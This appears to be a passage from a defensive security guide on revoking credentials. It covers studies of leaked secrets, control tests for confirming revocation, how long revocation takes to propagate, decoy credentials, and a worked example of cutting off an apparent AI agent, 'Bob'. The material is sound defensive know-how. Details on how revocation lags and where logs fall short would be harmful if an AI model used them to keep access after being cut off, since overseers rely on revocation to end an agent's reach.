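Demir and colleagues examined about 10 million websites as they stood in September 2025 and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services. The credentials had been public for an average of 12 months. The researchers emailed the owners, checked the websites and credentials every day for two weeks, and checked again on day 172.

| | Day 0 | Day 14 | Day 172 |
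|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed credentials still on the websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Credentials that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

Within two weeks, the owners removed half of the credentials from their websites but revoked only 26%. The researchers think some owners believed that removal was enough, while others used the same credential for several purposes and found it too much trouble to revoke. They attribute the later rise in exposed credentials to owners accidentally putting them back, which does no harm if the credentials have been revoked.

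Some owners thought their exposed keys were harmless. One developer said his key could only read public code, but when he checked, he found that it gave full access to his repositories, including firmware used in drones and toys. He then revoked the key.

Removing a string from a web page or repository doesn't affect copies elsewhere. The Turing Way's *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?* warns that deleted code may still be available in clones, forks, cached pages and pull requests. Undoing the change doesn't help either, because the original version stays in the project's history, according to GitHub's documentation. When GitHub cleared its own backlog of exposed secrets, it revoked or replaced each one where it could before considering whether to rewrite the history.

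Deleting the repository first can also make the key harder to revoke. Truffle Security, which sells secret-scanning software, points out that the owner can then no longer see which key was in the repository. It adds that automated scanners have probably already saved the key by then.

GitGuardian, another vendor, has the longest-running figures. Its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that of the secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. GitGuardian says 77% of those it found in 2025 still worked. It attributes this to owners' fear of causing an outage. Its sample includes only types of secret it can check, and some that still work may belong to abandoned projects with nothing worth stealing. But Demir and colleagues, who have no product to sell, found that 56% of the credentials they were tracking still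 worked almost six months after they contacted the owners.

### Testing each string with controls

To check a revocation, Alice presents each old string to the service that used to accept it and expects a refusal. A refusal alone is weak evidence, because a service that is down refuses every request. She therefore also sends the same request with a live credential, which should succeed, and with an invented string, which should fail.

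| Old string | Live credential | Invented string | What Alice can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | Accepted | Refused | The server that replied no longer accepts the old string |
| Accepted | Accepted | Refused | The old string still works |
| Refused | Refused | Refused | Nothing, since the service may be down or blocking her |
| Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Nothing, since the request may need no credential or her client may be using a saved login |

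Demir and colleagues probably ran into the problem in the third row. They began with fewer working credentials than exposed ones, and they think three of the services had blocked their address. Without a working credential for each service, a tester could mistake a blocked address for a revoked credential.

Alice should also try each string before noon and note that it works. If she copied the API key into her record without its last character, the service would refuse it both before and after the revocation, and only the earlier test would reveal the mistake.

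The tests need a fresh client, one with no cookies, saved logins or open connections. If Alice opens Bob's download link in her usual browser, the site may show her the file because she is logged in, or the browser may show a copy it saved earlier.

The request should be harmless but depend on the access Alice means to end. Demir and colleagues checked AWS keys with a call that returns only the account's identifier, and they looked only at whether it succeeded. This call is a good test of whether a key exists, but AWS answers it even when an administrator has denied the key every permission, so it can't confirm a revocation done that way. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a test program that tries to connect to a storage folder and reports whether its credentials are valid. Alice could do the same with a file that contains nothing private.

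Other items need different tests. If a refresh token still works, testing it creates a new access token, which Alice must then void too. To test a webhook, she can make a trivial change to the project and check the service's delivery log. A second webhook that sends to her own address serves as the control, since it should still deliver a message. By GitGuardian's count, 46% of critical leaked secrets can't be tested automatically, so Alice may have to write her own test for something like an internal database password.

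One round of tests isn't enough to confirm a revocation if it reaches servers at different times. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, reports ten trials for the security vendor Aikido. In each, he deleted a Google API key and sent three to five requests a second with it until all requests had failed for several minutes. The keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of around 16.

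The servers stopped accepting a deleted key at different times. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. If Alice had sent one request at that point in the second trial, she would have had a 95% chance of a refusal and might have concluded that the key no longer worked. Even if she had sent 20 requests, there would have been about a 36% chance that all of them failed, assuming they were independent. Results also varied by region, so she should test from more than one place if she can.

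Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes after deleting one of these keys. Google service account keys stopped working in about five seconds, so the delay depends on the type of credential. Google at first declined to fix the problem but reopened Leon's report on 22 May 2026, and the delay may have changed since then.

Alice should run the tests straight after the revocation, to catch mistakes early, and again once the longest cache or propagation time of any service involved has passed. Kenney and colleagues recommend testing revocation and the disabling of connectors as part of normal operations. If she rehearsed with a worthless key, she would know before noon how long to wait.

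### Refused attempts and decoy credentials

Alice can't test strings she doesn't know about, so she should keep watching the logs. If somebody presents Bob's old API key at 15:00, after she has stopped his program, a copy probably exists somewhere else. When AWS credentials leak, the UK Ministry of Justice instructs staff to search the activity log for anything done with the exposed key.

Some services make refused attempts hard to trace. Leon found that Google's monitoring page groups requests made with any deleted key under the label "apikey:UNKNOWN". An entry there might come from a thief, or from one of Alice's own programs that still has an old key in its settings. The absence of refused attempts doesn't prove that nobody has a copy of a deleted key, because someone may have one and not have tried it yet.

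A decoy credential looks real but gives no useful access, and its owner gets an alert when anyone tries it. Alice could put one in a settings file that Bob can read but has no reason to use. An alert would suggest that someone had copied the file's contents, and if she used a different decoy in each file, it would also show which file. An agent looking for a way to log in might also try a decoy by mistake, so she should check Bob's activity before assuming theft.

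A post on longform.social reports an experiment with decoy AWS keys on a server made to look like an AI research system. In six cases in May 2026, intruders tested the keys between 30 and 105 seconds after collecting them. Attempts to use the keys continued for at least 17 hours after the server shut down. The post hasn't been independently reviewed, and six cases on one server can't show how quickly thieves usually act.

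### Bob's access after noon

Suppose Alice's morning with Bob was Tuesday 6 October 2026, and she follows the steps. At 12:00 she stops his program and turns off the membrane. The issuer voids his refresh and access tokens at 12:01, and she cancels his API key, which nobody else uses, at 12:02. The project service signed the download link with a key it uses for all its customers, so at 12:03 she renames the file instead. She blocks Bob's network access at 12:04 and deletes the webhook at 12:05.

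The project server may reuse the issuer's answers for 60 seconds, and the search server checks only a token's signature and expiry time. The API service may take 30 minutes to apply a cancellation everywhere. The table gives the longest time each item could keep working after noon, with a separate row for each of the two session tokens.

| Item | If Alice only turns off the membrane | If she follows the steps |
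|---|---|---|
| Folder object | Stops at once | Stops at once |
| Download link | 6 days 22 hours | 3 minutes |
| API key | No end | 32 minutes |
| Access token | 5 minutes | 2 minutes on the project server, 5 on the search server |
| Refresh token | 29 days 21 hours | 1 minute |
| Customer list | Beyond recall | Beyond recall |
| Webhook | No end | 5 minutes |

The access token figures are for the token Bob renewed at 11:50. If Ted had a usable copy of the refresh token and used it to renew just before 12:01, his new access token would work on the search server until almost 12:16. Alice can check the issuer's log for renewals after 11:50.

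If she voided only the access token, anyone able to use the refresh token could get a new access token within seconds and keep access for 29 days and 21 hours, plus up to 15 minutes if the last renewal came just before the refresh token expired. Some issuers, such as Google, prevent this by also voiding the refresh token when someone revokes its access token. Voiding these tokens would not affect the API key, the link or the webhook.

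### Common failures

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dares void a shared key | Several programs appear in the log under one key, and the revocation stays unfinished | Give each of the other programs its own key, then void the shared one |
| One key created another | The issuer lists a key that isn't in Alice's record, created with Bob's credential | Void both, then look for anything the second key created |
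| The tester used a cached session | An invented string works as well as the old one | Repeat the test from a fresh client |
| The tester checked too soon | The service refuses some requests and accepts others | Wait for the longest delay and repeat |
| Someone restored an account too early | Requests with an old token start succeeding again | Disable the account until the last token expires |

Demir and colleagues found that the most popular websites revoked exposed credentials less often than moderately popular ones did. Shared keys may explain this, as the researchers suggest that the most popular sites may use each credential in more places.

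A key that is used to create other keys can be easier to spot. *GCP Incident report*, from the security monitoring company Expel, describes a service account that had only created service account keys and enabled service accounts over seven days. The requests came through Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. Expel's analysts concluded that someone had probably stolen the account's credentials. Deleting only the stolen credential would leave the new keys working.

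### A statement of what was done

Alice's colleagues may take "Bob's access is revoked" to mean that he no longer has the customer list. A useful statement separates what she ended from what has yet to expire and what she can't get back. Hers might read:

> Alice revoked Bob's access to the customer project on 6 October 2026 (all times UTC). She stopped his program and turned off his membrane at 12:00. By 12:05 she had voided his session tokens and API key, renamed the file behind his download link, blocked his network access and deleted his webhook. At 12:35 she tested every recorded string from a fresh client, and the services refused them all but accepted her live credentials. She found no other keys, accounts or webhooks created with Bob's access, and then deleted her stored copies of the strings. Bob's last access token expired at 12:05, and the issuer's log shows no renewal after 11:50.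 The signature on the download link is valid until 10:00 on 13 October, so nobody should reuse the file's old name before then. The model provider keeps its log of Bob's session until 5 November. Alice can't take back the full customer list, which Bob read and whoever runs him may have a copy of, or the update the webhook sent to his address at 12:03. She also can't tell whether anyone copied Bob's strings before noon. Alerts for refused attempts and for the decoy key will stay on until 5 November.
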